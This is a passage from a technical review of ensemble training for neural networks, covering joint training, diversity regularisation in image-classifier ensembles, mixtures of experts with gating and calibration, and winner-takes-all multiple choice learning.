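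Lin and colleagues also tried to rescue an ensemble partway through training. After one pass of joint training, they continued training one copy with β = 1 and another with β = 0.9. Within about 20 steps, the members of the second copy had much more similar losses, and the aggregate's training loss fell below that of the first copy. This is fairly direct evidence that the members had been stuck, but each version was run only once, as was each setting in the other language-model experiments.

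The clearest evidence for the optimisation account comes from a small artificial problem in which no single logistic regression can fit the data well, but an average of two very different ones can. Lin and colleagues trained ensembles of eight members from 24 starting points. With the joint objective (β = 1), nine of the 24 ensembles were still stuck in a poor arrangement at the end of a long run. With β = 0.99, all 24 found the right arrangement within a hundredth of that time. The joint objective was much harder to minimise, but the few ensembles that found the right arrangement with it had a slightly lower loss on new data, 0.362 compared with 0.376.

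Language models gave a similar result. For three of the four base models, loss on new questions was lowest at a β between 0 and 1. With Qwen3-4B, for example, it was 0.31 at β = 0.7 and 0.41 at β = 1. Independent training fitted the training data best on that model but did not give the lowest loss on new questions. A moderate amount of shared credit can therefore improve the aggregate forecast, as long as each member is also scored on its own predictions.

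### Comparing the explanations

Starvation cannot explain every failure of joint training, because it occurs only when an ensemble averages probabilities. When an ensemble averages logits, every member receives the same training signal on its logits, no matter how badly it performs. Webb and colleagues averaged logits and still found that joint training failed with DenseNets. Jeffares and colleagues found that joint training did about equally badly on CIFAR with either kind of averaging.

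Opposite offsets also depend on the kind of averaging, but here averaging logits leaves more room for them. Logits can move apart by any amount without changing their average. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so if five members give the correct answer an average of 0.99, each must have given it at least 0.95. An ensemble that averages probabilities therefore has little room for offsets on training examples it fits this closely. The CIFAR ensembles eventually reached a low training loss, so collusion can explain their poor test results only partly, if at all.

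Joint training may leave the loss flat in some directions under both kinds of averaging. Webb and colleagues calculate the curvature of the loss near a good fit, for averaged logits and a single output. They find that the loss curves only 1 − β times as much when members move apart without changing their average as when they all move together. At β = 0.99 the loss is a hundred times flatter when members move apart, and at β = 1 it is completely flat. Simple gradient methods tend to work poorly when curvature is this uneven, and the flatness also allows offsets to persist. The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, since Jeffares and colleagues also suggest in an appendix that joint training is harder to optimise.

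Several experiments could separate these explanations. The simplest is to train for longer and report training and test loss. Lin and colleagues stopped after three passes, so their jointly trained ensembles might have caught up later. If the training loss stays high however long training continues, optimisation is the problem. If the training loss is low but the test loss is high, as on CIFAR, the solution generalises badly.

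Another test, which reverses the order of Lin and colleagues' rescue experiment, is to train the members independently until they are good and then switch to joint training. If the joint loss is merely hard to minimise from a poor start, the ensemble should keep or improve its test performance. If joint training itself leads to solutions that generalise badly, test loss should rise even as training loss falls.

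There is some evidence that the starting point matters. Lin and colleagues found that stronger base models needed less weight on the members' own losses, whereas Webb and colleagues found that joint training was worse for more capable networks. The results may differ because Webb and colleagues started from random weights, so a capable network could fit the data before the others had learned anything. Lin and colleagues' stronger base models already gave correct answers a reasonable probability, which keeps every member's responsibility from falling too low. The four base models also differed in model family and earlier training, so the comparison between them is only suggestive.

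For the brain recordings, the useful test would give each position in a group its own network, while still averaging the logits and training on the same data. Separate networks could develop opposite offsets, and one of them could dominate. If the separate networks failed where the shared network succeeded, the October result would no longer count against collusion or dominance as explanations for the failure of ordinary ensembles.

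## Raising and lowering diversity in 574 image-classification ensembles

Full joint training is one extreme. A designer can also score each member on its own predictions while mildly rewarding disagreement, or penalising it. Abe and colleagues tried both on 574 ensembles of image classifiers to find out whether the old advice to make members differ, which works for decision trees, also holds for large neural networks. Their work first appeared in 2023 and was published in a journal in 2024. There was already some reason for doubt, because bagging helps trees, but *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) notes that resampling the data often harms deep networks.

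### Four measures of disagreement

Each ensemble in the study minimises

members' average loss + γ × disagreement.

At γ = 0 the members train independently. A negative γ rewards disagreement and a positive γ penalises it. (One figure caption in the article has the signs the other way round.) Abe and colleagues measured disagreement in four ways:

- diversity itself, under the log loss;
- the variance of the probabilities that the members give to the correct class, divided by a multiple of the largest of them;
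- the Jensen-Shannon divergence between each member's prediction and the average of the others;
- the entropy of the average prediction minus the members' average entropy, where entropy measures how widely a prediction spreads its probability over the classes.

When the measure is diversity itself, −γ equals β in Jeffares and colleagues' objective, so γ = −0.9 means β = 0.9 and γ = −1 means full joint training. Positive values of γ lie on the other side of independent training and penalize members for differing.

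Each ensemble averaged the probabilities from four networks of the same design, or three on ImageNet. The small networks were ResNet-8 and LeNet, a design from the 1990s. The large ones included ResNet-18, VGG-11, WideResNet and DenseNet, all of which make accurate but overconfident predictions. Most ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and the rest on ImageNet or TinyImageNet, a reduced version of it.

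### Small networks gained and large networks lost

Abe and colleagues counted an ensemble as better or worse than ordinary ensembles only if its test accuracy differed from theirs by more than two standard errors.

| Disagreement | Members | Ensembles | Better | No significant difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded | Small | 86 | 73% | 13% | 14% |
| Rewarded | Large | 134 | 10% | 29% | 61% |
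| Penalised | Small | 82 | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| Penalised | Large | 149 | 24% | 50% | 26% |

(The article's counts vary slightly from place to place. The split in the last row comes from a count of 155.)

Rewarding disagreement usually helped small networks and usually harmed large ones. Penalising it usually harmed small networks, but 74 per cent of the large-network ensembles performed as well as before or better. This last result is the most surprising, because the usual advice implies that an ensemble should perform worse when its members become more alike.

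For ensembles of small networks, the results depended on how disagreement was measured. Rewarding the variance of the correct-class probabilities helped all 20 ensembles that used it. Of the 12 small-network ensembles that got worse, 11 used the divergence between each member and the others. No measure worked well for large networks, where rewarding disagreement harmed between half and about seven in ten ensembles, depending on the measure.

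Each ensemble is one combination of network, dataset, measure and γ, and a mild setting counts as much as an extreme one, so the 61 per cent is not the chance that a well-chosen γ would do harm. The two-standard-error band is also probably too narrow on CIFAR-10, where Abe and colleagues formed the ordinary ensembles by choosing four networks from the same five. Any two of these ensembles share at least three networks, which makes them look more consistent than they are. Some of the 10 per cent of large-network ensembles that improved may have done so by chance, as may some of those that got worse.

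On ImageNet, three ResNet-18s reached an accuracy of 71.49 per cent with independent training, 71.10 per cent at γ = −0.5 and 70.16 per cent at γ = −0.9. A small penalty on disagreement (γ = 0.1) gave 71.37 per cent. Abe and colleagues were unable to repeat these runs, so the smaller differences may be noise. The loss of 1.3 percentage points at γ = −0.9 is much smaller than the 5.4 points that Jeffares and colleagues' five ResNet-18s lost under full joint training. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the comparison fits the earlier finding that most of the damage occurs very close to β = 1.

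Abe and colleagues report that, as with accuracy, rewarding disagreement helped small-network ensembles and harmed large-network ones on log loss, Brier score and expected calibration error. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. They plot log loss for both small and large networks but calibration error only for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, so there is much less evidence on calibration than on accuracy. The accuracy results also held on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of similar photographs.

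Rewarding disagreement made large networks considerably worse on their own, and the added diversity did not make up for it. The same reward sometimes made small networks both more accurate individually and more diverse.

A further test used simple networks of four sizes on tabular land-cover data. Any reward for disagreement improved the results of the smallest networks, which had two layers of 32 units, and worsened those of the largest, which had eight layers of 1,024 units. With eight layers of 512 units, a mild reward helped and a strong one hurt. Webb and colleagues had found a similar middle range with ensembles that average logits.

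### Why confident, correct predictions leave little room

Abe and colleagues trace the difference between small and large networks to predictions that are already confident and right. Suppose four members each give the correct answer a probability of 99 per cent. None of them can rise by more than one point, so if one falls by much, the average falls too. Even if the other three all rose to 100 per cent, one member could fall only to 96 before the average dropped below 99.

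The table compares this case with one in which the members are unsure, using the log loss.

| Probabilities for the correct answer | Average | Members' average loss | Diversity | Loss of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99, 99, 99, 99 | 99% | 0.010 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 99, 99, 99, 50 | 87% | 0.181 | 0.039 | 0.142 |
| 40, 40, 40, 40 | 40% | 0.916 | 0 | 0.916 |
| 60, 60, 20, 20 | 40% | 1.060 | 0.144 | 0.916 |

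When one of the confident members drops to 50 per cent, diversity rises by 0.039 but the members' average loss rises by 0.171, so the aggregate forecast gets much worse. The unsure members can move both up and down, so they can spread out a long way without changing the average. If spreading out leads one of them to discover something useful, the average improves.

Large networks make many confident predictions. In an ensemble of ResNet-50s on ImageNet, about 55 per cent of the predictions had a confidence above 0.9, and about 95 per cent of those were correct. A regulariser that affected only the mistakes would do no harm there, but it would have to detect errors perfectly. To check whether diversity training affected only mistakes, Abe and colleagues found the test images on which the diversity-trained members disagreed most. An ordinary ensemble had usually classified those images correctly.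 The same was true of small networks and random forests, but they make fewer confident, correct predictions that a regulariser could spoil.

This explains why disagreement on such images is harmful, but not why training produces it. With diversity itself as the measure, the training loss is still lowest when every member gives the correct answer a probability of 100 per cent, for any γ above −1. The reward instead seems to weaken the correction for members that lag behind, as in Lin and colleagues' account of responsibility starvation. In the second row of the table, the member at 50 per cent has a weight of 0.25 under independent training and about 0.15 at γ = −0.9. The entropy-based measure is more directly harmful. With four members and γ below about −0.72, a member that gives the correct answer a probability of 100 per cent can lower the training loss by moving a little probability to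 a wrong answer, even if the other three are also certain and right.

The account also fits the log loss better than it fits accuracy. If the members give the correct label an average probability of 87 per cent, the ensemble still chooses that label, so their probabilities have to fall much further before it makes a mistake.

Regression can avoid the problem because its outputs have no upper limit. If two members correctly predict 6 and then move to 4 and 8, their average is still 6. Abe and colleagues tested this idea by training large image classifiers with the squared loss, which treats the class labels as numbers to predict. Rewarding disagreement improved 12 of the 16 ensembles. This supports the explanation, although the experiment still used image classification rather than ordinary regression data. They also tried label smoothing, which trains networks to give the correct class a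 probability slightly below 100 per cent, and found that it reduced the harm but did not remove it.

Averaged logits have no upper limit either, so one member's low logit can cancel another's high one. Yet Webb and colleagues' ensembles of large DenseNets, which averaged logits, got steadily worse as β rose. The ceiling on probabilities can therefore explain only part of why large networks do badly. Abe and colleagues limit their claim to averaged probabilities.

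The paper offers only an untested hypothesis about why penalising disagreement does so little harm. Larger networks tend to vary less from one training run to the next, and a penalty on disagreement might imitate that effect.

### Stronger members against more varied ones

A regulariser that increases diversity makes large networks worse. Combining different designs that perform equally well might increase diversity without this drawback. In a second experiment, Abe and colleagues combined 304 networks that had already been trained independently into more than 1,000 ensembles. Most contained four different networks with similar performance, while others contained several copies of one design, trained from different random starts.

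Among ensembles whose members were equally good, the mixed ones usually had a slightly lower log loss. This advantage was far smaller than the differences between strong and weak members. The best ensembles contained the best networks, even though those networks made nearly identical predictions. This was also true on deliberately degraded images.

Some of the drop in diversity follows from arithmetic. The log loss of an aggregate forecast cannot be negative, so diversity cannot exceed the members' average loss. Members with an average loss of 2 might have a diversity of 1, but if their average loss fell to 0.15, their diversity could be at most 0.15. The finding that excellent networks disagree little therefore means that disagreement has little loss left to reduce. It is not evidence that disagreement has become harmful.

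In random forests, by contrast, diversity and accuracy both rose as the trees became deeper, and the best forest was the most diverse. Abe and colleagues found where one pattern changes to the other by training simple classifiers of increasing width on handwritten digits. Wider classifiers always made better ensembles. The improvement came from greater diversity until the individual classifiers were wide enough to fit all the training data. Beyond that width, diversity fell and the improvement came from better individual classifiers. Ensembles of ResNets showed a similar turning point as the networks became wider or deeper.

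The advice for someone choosing from a collection of trained models is to start with the strongest, and to prefer variety among models of about equal strength. However, the experiment did not hold computation constant. Stronger networks usually need more of it, so the results do not show how to use a fixed amount.

### Regularisers that improved robustness and calibration

Mehrtens, González and Mukhopadhyay (2022), in *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They trained ensembles of five ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 and tested them on clean photographs and heavily corrupted versions. Two of the four regularisers they compared did well.

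One of these, called ADP, makes members disagree only about the wrong classes. If every member gives the correct class, "cat", 99 per cent, one can put most of the remaining 1 per cent on "dog" and another can put it on "fox". The second, Sample Diversity, generates images of random noise and trains the members to give unrelated outputs for those images only, not for the photographs.

Mehrtens and colleagues also varied how many weights the members shared. In a standard ensemble each member is a separate network, but in a batch ensemble all members use the same main weights and each adds only a small adjustment. The table shows averages over three runs.

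| Ensemble | Regulariser | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Calibration error, clean | Calibration error, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | None | 93.6% | 54.3% | 0.023 | 0.170 |
| Separate networks | ADP | 93.3% | 54.9% | 0.032 | 0.126 |
| Separate networks | Sample Diversity | 93.3% | 57.9% | 0.022 | 0.134 |
| Batch ensemble | None | 90.5% | 51.2% | 0.097 | 0.285 |
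| Batch ensemble | ADP | 90.6% | 51.7% | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Batch ensemble | Sample Diversity | 90.4% | 54.5% | 0.037 | 0.175 |

On clean photographs, neither regulariser improved the accuracy of separate networks, and ADP made their calibration worse. The regularisers helped mostly on corrupted photographs, or when the members shared weights and so had little diversity to begin with. With Sample Diversity, two members that shared only their early layers classified 54.1 per cent of the corrupted photographs correctly, compared with 52.3 per cent for five members without it.

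These results contradict Abe and colleagues less than they may seem to. An ensemble that is right about only 54 per cent of the images makes many mistakes that disagreement among its members could correct. The two successful regularisers also did not spread out the probabilities for the correct class. The other two did, and Mehrtens and colleagues suggest that this is why they performed worse. One of them, a version of negative correlation learning, was so unstable that it needed a very weak penalty.

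Network size matters here too. Despite its name, ResNet-20 is much smaller than ResNet-18. Its layers are narrower, so it has roughly 0.3 million parameters compared with 11 million. Mehrtens and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with ResNet-44, using the design with shared early layers, and both regularisers still helped on corrupted images. But ResNet-44 is also far smaller than ResNet-18, so this does not show that the benefit would hold in Abe and colleagues' large networks.

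Mehrtens and colleagues rescaled each ensemble's confidence before measuring calibration, using labelled test images with the same level of corruption. A user who meets unexpected corruption would not have those labels, and the methods might rank differently on raw probabilities. The benefits were also less consistent on CIFAR-100, where ADP lowered the calibration error of separate networks on corrupted photographs from 0.058 to 0.032 but raised it on clean ones from 0.055 to 0.128.

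### Labels on which people disagree

The argument about confident, correct predictions depends on each example having one right answer. If four of six people call a post hateful, a model predicting the split should output 67 per cent. Members' predictions can then fall above or below that figure, so diversity would probably do less harm.

Cui, Huang and Abeynayake (2026), in *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision*, studied this kind of task with four text datasets, covering misogyny in Arabic, abuse of chatbots, hate speech about Brexit and general offensiveness. They trained the members first and froze them. A second stage learned only how many members to use and how much weight to give each, with a term that could reward or penalise disagreement. The ensemble's reward therefore could not change the members' own probabilities.

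With their combined objective, rewarding disagreement lowered the average log loss by 0.099, from 0.532 to 0.432. Nearly everything depended on one dataset:

| Dataset | Without the reward | With the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic misogyny | 0.605 | 0.572 |
| Abuse of chatbots | 0.232 | 0.294 |
| Brexit hate speech | 0.775 | 0.347 |
| Offensiveness | 0.515 | 0.516 |

Across the other three datasets, the average loss rose slightly. The Brexit result is doubtful because its test set has only 168 posts and the starting loss of 0.775 looks like an unlucky run. Cui and colleagues ran the same objective without the disagreement term a second time, as the baseline for the penalty, and got a loss of 0.361 on the Brexit posts. Average losses over the four datasets were 0.532 and 0.424 in the two sets of runs without the term, a difference as large as the benefit attributed to the reward.

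The complete method did much better than earlier ones, with a log loss of 0.215 on the chatbot data compared with 0.558 for the best previous ensemble. But versions without the disagreement term reached 0.22 to 0.23, so most of that improvement must come from other parts of the method. The work gives a good reason to treat contested labels differently, but little evidence yet that rewarding disagreement helps with them.

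### How far the result reaches

Abe and colleagues' main result applies most directly to ensembles that average the probabilities of separate networks, when those networks fit their training data well and classify images with clear labels. "Large" should be read relative to the task, because their large networks are tiny by 2026 standards and a far bigger model may still have low confidence in most of its predictions.

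The language-model experiments gave mixed results. Yunis's small models were very unsure about the next token, which left them plenty of room to disagree, but rewarding disagreement did not help. Room to disagree is evidently not enough if the members have nothing different to learn. Most of Lin and colleagues' models, which had billions of parameters, did best on new questions with a moderate amount of joint training. This contradicts a simple rule that diversity harms large networks.

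One possible reason is that Lin and colleagues' members shared a frozen model and differed only in their adapters. Mehrtens and colleagues also saw larger benefits to calibration on clean photographs when members shared most of their weights. In both cases the baseline ensemble's members had limited freedom to differ, whereas Abe and colleagues started with separate networks that already differed because of their random initialization. No experiment has varied the amount of sharing and the size of a language model together, so this remains a guess. A search for γ in a new ensemble should include zero and some positive values, since a penalty on disagreement improved about a quarter of the large image-network ensembles.

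## Experts that compete through a gate

An ensemble with fixed weights makes poor use of specialists, because a member that is excellent on a tenth of the inputs has the same influence on the rest. A mixture of experts lets the weights depend on the input. It has several networks, called experts, and another network, the gate, which computes a weight for each expert from the input. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues wanted each expert to learn one part of a task, so that learning one part would not interfere with learning another. A gate does not guarantee this division, which also depends heavily on the training loss.

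### Three losses for the same experts

Let g_i be the gate's weight for expert i, f_i the expert's output and y the target. Jacobs and colleagues compare three losses, written here for a single number:

- the blended loss, (y − Σ g_i f_i)²;
- the gate-weighted loss, Σ g_i (y − f_i)²;
- the mixture loss, −ln Σ g_i exp(−½(y − f_i)²).

The blended loss scores only the combined output, as joint training does. The gate-weighted loss is the expected error of one expert picked at random, with the gate's weights as the probabilities. With fixed, equal weights, it amounts to independent training. The mixture loss measures, up to a constant, how improbable the observed target would be if it were the output of an expert picked the same way, plus Gaussian noise.

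Suppose the gate gives two experts equal weight, the target is 6, and one expert predicts 7. The table shows the push on that expert when the other expert predicts 3, and after the other improves to 6.

| Loss | Other expert predicts 3 | Other expert predicts 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Blended | up 1 | down 0.5 |
| Gate-weighted | down 1 | down 1 |
| Mixture | down 0.98 | down 0.38 |

Under the blended loss, the push on the expert changes direction even though its prediction and the target stay the same. Each expert has to correct the error the others leave, so a change in one alters the task for the rest. Jacobs and colleagues argue that this tends to make many experts contribute to every case. Under the other two losses, each expert has to produce the whole answer. Other experts can change how strongly it learns from an example, but not the direction in which its prediction is pushed.

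Jacobs and colleagues found that the gate-weighted loss worked but the mixture loss worked better, and they traced the difference to the start of training. While the gate weights are equal, the gate-weighted loss pushes each expert in proportion to its error, so the worst expert for an example learns it fastest. The expert at 3 gets three times the push of the expert at 7. The mixture loss pushes the expert at 3 by only 0.05 and the expert at 7 by 0.98. With the mixture loss, the closest expert learns fastest whenever all the experts are off by more than 1, which helps them develop different skills.

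### Responsibility as a weight on learning

The mixture loss has a simple gradient, which is easiest to see with experts that output probabilities. Let p_i be the probability that expert i gave to the outcome that occurred. The mixture gave it P = Σ g_i p_i, and the loss is −ln P. If a small adjustment to expert i changes p_i, then P changes by g_i times as much. A small change in p_i also equals p_i times the change in ln p_i. Therefore

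gradient of ln P = (g_i p_i / P) × gradient of ln p_i.

The last factor is the gradient the expert would get if it trained alone on the log score. The fraction in front of it is the expert's responsibility, r_i. By Bayes' rule, this is the probability that expert i produced the outcome, if the gate had picked one expert at random. *A competitive modular connectionist architecture* (Jacobs and Jordan, 1991) derives the same result for Gaussian experts. It also shows that the gradient of ln P with respect to the gate's logit for expert i is r_i − g_i, so training moves the gate's weights towards the responsibilities.

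Suppose two experts have equal gate weights and assign the outcome probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. The mixture's probability is then 0.6, and the experts' responsibilities are 0.45/0.6 = 75 per cent and 0.15/0.6 = 25 per cent. The first expert trains on this example at three quarters of full strength and the second at one quarter, while the gate shifts weight towards the first expert on similar inputs.

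The proportional prize would also be split 75 to 25, but a contestant tries to increase her own share, whereas the experts and the gate are all trained to maximise ln P. If the second expert improves from 0.3 to 0.9, the first expert's share falls to 50 per cent, and a contestant in its place would lose a third of her prize. In the mixture, the common loss falls from 0.51 to 0.11, and the first expert learns less from that example. Halving both probabilities would leave the prize shares unchanged but raise the mixture's loss by 0.69.

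An expert with more responsibility can still receive a smaller correction. The signal on each expert's own logit is r_i(1 − p_i), which is 0.075 for the first expert and 0.175 for the second, because the first has less error left to correct. Independent training would give signals of 0.1 and 0.7. The mixture loss therefore cuts the weaker expert's correction from seven times the stronger one's to a little over twice.

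For classifiers that use the log loss, the blended and mixture losses are the same, since P is also the probability in the blended forecast. Training on this loss with fixed, equal gate weights is the same joint training that led to responsibility starvation in Lin and colleagues' language models. A gate makes starvation less of a problem, because an expert with little responsibility for one kind of input can have a lot for another.

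### How an early lead grows

Identical experts with equal gate weights would receive identical training signals and stay identical, so specialisation has to start from small random differences. Suppose expert A gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on one kind of input and 0.4 on another, and expert B does the reverse. Each starts with 60 per cent of the responsibility for the inputs it handles better. The gate then gives each expert more weight on those inputs, so the expert trains more on them and its lead grows until it specialises in them.

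If A instead gives 0.6 on both kinds of input and B gives 0.4 on both, the same feedback favours A everywhere. A may then take over completely if it can learn to handle both kinds, because little in training would bring B back. If A is too simple for that, it will do badly on some inputs, and B can gain responsibility for those.

B may also recover very slowly, even when its predictions would help. The gate's signal for an expert, r_i − g_i, equals g_i(p_i/P − 1), so it is small whenever the gate weight is small. At equal weights, an expert that gives the outcome a probability of 0.9 while its rival gives 0.3 gets a gate signal of 0.25. With the same predictions but a gate weight of 1 per cent, its signal is 0.019, about a thirteenth as strong.

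*Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Xu, Deng and Zeng, 2026) analyses this problem for the blended squared loss. In one two-expert case, the time an expert needs to recover is roughly inversely proportional to its initial gate weight. If the experts can move freely towards a common target, every expert keeps some weight in the long run. A takeover can therefore last for much of a training run without being permanent.

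Theory offers some reassurance about gradient training in general. *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (2026) proves that training the gate and experts together on the likelihood can reach a very accurate solution in a reasonable number of steps. The proof assumes linear experts, a Gaussian gate, enough experts and effectively unlimited data. The amount of data may also affect specialisation. According to *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (2026), Kang and Oh found that experts stay unspecialised with few training examples, and that the gate starts to divide the inputs once the number of examples passes a critical point.

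### The vowel experiments

Jacobs and colleagues tested the mixture loss on recordings of 75 people saying four vowels, roughly those in "heed", "hid", "hod" and "hud". The inputs were the first two formants, which are resonant frequencies of the vocal tract. On these measurements, "heed" overlaps with "hid", and "hod" overlaps with "hud". Each expert could draw only one straight line between classes. The comparison networks had a single hidden layer and about as many parameters as the mixtures. All the systems trained on 50 of the speakers until they reached the same squared error, and each system was run 25 times.

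| System | Correct on new speakers | Average passes through the data |
|---|---|---|
| 4 experts | 90% | 1,124 |
| 8 experts | 90% | 1,083 |
| Network with 6 hidden units | 90% | 2,209 |
| Network with 12 hidden units | 90% | 2,435 |

The mixtures learned about twice as fast but were no more accurate. At first, all the experts moved towards the same compromise line. Then some began to receive more error from one pair of vowels, and the experts diverged. In one run with eight experts, one expert learned to tell "heed" from "hid", while two others shared the slightly curved boundary between "hod" and "hud". The gate gave the other five almost no weight. In every run, only two or three experts remained active.

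In an informal replication, cybertronai's *Vowel discrimination via adaptive mixtures of local experts*, the gate again dropped two of four experts, and the remaining two divided the vowels into the same two pairs. Over five runs, the mixture was right 92.8 per cent of the time on new speakers, compared with 90.1 per cent for a network of the same size. But the mixture needed about 22 passes to reach 90 per cent accuracy, while the network needed only 12. The replication's explanation is that there were only two inputs, but that can't be the reason because the 1991 experiment used the same two. The replication used a different training procedure and stopping point, so the original speed advantage may depend on such details.

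Nowlan and Hinton (1991), in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, tested mixtures of 10 or 20 experts on a harder task with ten vowels. In most versions, the experts received only the formants and the gate received only information about the speaker, while the single network received both. The table gives error rates on new speakers, averaged over 20 test sets.

| Information besides the formants | Mixture | Single network |
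|---|---|---|
| None | 15.1% | 23.3% |
| Man, woman or child | 13.5% | 18.4% |
| Speaker's formant range | 12.8% | 16.2% |
| Both of these | 6.2% | 16.1% |
| Speaker's identity | 6.4% | not tested |

The single networks had higher errors on the training data than the mixtures had on new speakers, so overfitting alone does not explain their worse results. The gap of ten percentage points with both kinds of speaker information calls for some caution, because Nowlan and Hinton trained the mixture in stages and found no easy way to do the same with a single network. They first trained three experts with the man, woman or child label, then copied the experts and refined them with the formant ranges. For the version with speaker identity, they used three vowels from each new speaker to select an expert and tested that expert on the speaker's other 17 recordings.

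The experts often divided the work sensibly. In one mixture whose gate received only the speaker's identity, one expert handled 84 per cent of the men and another handled 87 per cent of the children, while the women were spread over several experts. When both the gate and the experts received only the formants, one expert always handled all four front vowels, which speakers make with the tongue towards the front of the mouth.

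These are real benefits from specialisation, but neither study compared its mixtures with an average of independently trained networks. The results show that a mixture can beat one network, but not how much of the gain came from competition rather than from having several predictors. Neither study measured the calibration of individual experts.

### When the gate divides the work badly

In *Improving Expert Specialization in Mixture of Experts*, Krishnamurthy, Watkins and Gärtner (2023) got much less sensible divisions from larger networks. They trained on the blended loss, which they call the original method, although Jacobs and colleagues had proposed replacing it. On 10,000 handwritten digits, the gate used only three of five experts. When they mixed digits with pictures of clothing, one expert handled some of each.

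Strange divisions might still work well, so Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested whether these did. They trained five experts on two digits each, trained a gate to choose among them, then froze the gate and trained five new experts with it. This mixture's test error was 8 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for new experts trained with the gate from ordinary training. When the data included both digits and clothing, the error was 10 per cent, compared with 15 per cent. Training loss was lower too, so ordinary training had missed a better solution. They conclude that the gate settles on a poor division early and then reinforces it.

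Forcing the gate to use all the experts equally does not reliably help, because a mixture can evidently have many active experts without much useful diversity. On CIFAR-100, an ordinary mixture of 20 experts used them so unevenly that it effectively had about two, and its error was 46.0 per cent. A penalty for unequal use raised the effective number to about 16 but also raised the error to 48.3 per cent. A penalty that instead encouraged the gate to send similar pictures to the same expert gave an error of 45.7 per cent, a difference within the variation between runs.

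A better starting point for the gate can help. In *Revisiting Single-gated Mixtures of Experts* (2023), the initial gate grouped images by features from a pretrained network. The experts specialised, with one handling almost all the dog breeds, and none became completely inactive.

### Biased experts with opposite errors

Jacobs (1997), in *Bias/Variance Analyses of Mixtures-of-Experts Architectures*, examined how the experts' errors are related. As with a plain average, a mixture's variance depends on the experts' variances and covariances. Jacobs found that the experts were biased and their estimates were negatively correlated. He contrasted them with systems whose members are unbiased and have uncorrelated errors.

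A small example shows how both properties can arise. Suppose that for one kind of input, the target is 3 half the time and 7 the other half, and the gate can't predict which. The mixture loss favours one expert near 3 and one near 7, with equal gate weights. Their blend is 5, the best single prediction under squared error. If the same expert ends up at 7 whatever the training sample, it is biased upwards by 2 and the other downwards by 2. If the training sample determines which expert ends up at 7, their errors are negatively correlated, because one is 2 too high whenever the other is 2 too low.

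These errors resemble the ones that negative correlation learning encourages, but they arise without a diversity penalty. They also don't have to cancel everywhere, because an expert can be badly biased on inputs outside its speciality without affecting the mixture if the gate gives it almost no weight there.

### What happens to an expert's probabilities

If an expert's gate weight is zero for some input, its responsibility is also zero. Its output for that input then has no effect on the loss, so training does not determine what that output should be. A softmax gate, the usual kind, never assigns a weight of exactly zero, but the training signal can become too small to matter.

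In the vowel experiment, the expert that distinguished "heed" from "hid" separated them with a straight line through the whole formant space. Its confidence grew with distance from the line, so it could be almost certain about a recording of "hod", even though that word contained neither vowel. This would not harm the mixture's predictions, because the gate would assign the recording to another expert.

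An expert can therefore be well calibrated on the inputs it receives but badly calibrated over all inputs. Suppose it forecasts a 90 per cent chance of an event for every input. If the event happens 90 per cent of the time on the half of the inputs that the gate sends it and 20 per cent of the time on the other half, it happens only 55 per cent of the time overall. *Healing Products of Gaussian Processes* (2021) uses the term "weak experts" for predictors that are calibrated only on part of the data. Its method gives more weight to experts that are more confident about an input. This works for its Gaussian processes because they are more confident near their training data, but an ordinary neural network can be very confident far from its training data.

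Calibration can also fail on inputs that experts share, for a less obvious reason. A proper score encourages honest forecasts if the weight on each example depends only on the input. Responsibility also depends on the outcome. Suppose that an event has a 70 per cent chance, that the gate weights are equal and that two experts forecast 80 and 60 per cent. When the event happens, the first expert's responsibility is 0.8/1.4, or 57 per cent. When it doesn't, the figure is 0.2/0.6, or 33 per cent. In the first expert's weighted training data, the event therefore happens

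0.7 × 0.57 / (0.7 × 0.57 + 0.3 × 0.33) = 80 per cent of the time.

The same calculation gives 60 per cent for the second expert. Each expert's weighted data match its own wrong forecast, so training leaves both forecasts unchanged, and their average, 70 per cent, is exactly right. Forecasts of 100 and 0 per cent with gate weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would give the same mixture forecast and loss. Training on a gate-weighted sum of the experts' own log scores would move both forecasts towards 70 per cent, because its weights do not depend on the outcome.

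The problem largely disappears where the gate gives one expert nearly all the weight, because that expert's responsibility is then usually close to 1 whatever the outcome. Nowlan and Hinton report that their gates nearly always ended up this way. Anyone using one expert's probability by itself should therefore check how much weight the gate gave that expert on the same input.

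## Training only the member with the best guess

With a softmax gate, every expert learns at least a little from every example. Multiple choice learning instead gives the whole training signal to one member. All the members make a prediction, and only the one with the lowest loss on that example learns from it. If L(f_i, y) is member i's loss when the target is y, the ensemble minimises

min over i of L(f_i, y),

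summed over the training examples. This is the winner-takes-all loss. If two members predict 3 and 7 and the target is 6, the member at 7 moves towards 6 and the member at 3 stays where it is.

Guzman-Rivera, Batra and Kohli proposed the method in 2012. They trained each member fully on the examples it had predicted best, reassigned the examples and started again, which is slow for deep networks. In *Stochastic Multiple Choice Learning for Training Diverse Deep Ensembles* (2016), Stefan Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues made the method practical by choosing the best member for each example at every training step.

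### A set of guesses, one of which should be right

The loss suits tasks in which a person or another program will choose among several answers. A photograph may show too little of a dog to identify its breed but still narrow it down to three. A single predictor has to produce a compromise, which can be worse than any of the real possibilities. Stefan Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that labels one animal as part horse and part cow. Under the winner-takes-all loss, each member can give a different answer. For example, when clutter made a dining table hard to see, one member marked the whole table and another omitted it.

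The natural measure for such a set is the share of inputs on which every member is wrong, called the best-guess error here and the oracle error in the literature. Winner-takes-all ensembles beat independently trained ones on the equivalent measures for classifying images, outlining objects and writing captions. Their sets of guesses are more likely to include a good one, but the user still has to pick it out.

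An ensemble can also have a low best-guess error without having learned anything. If one member always answers "yes" and another always answers "no", the best-guess error is zero on any yes-or-no question.

### An outcome that happens 70 per cent of the time

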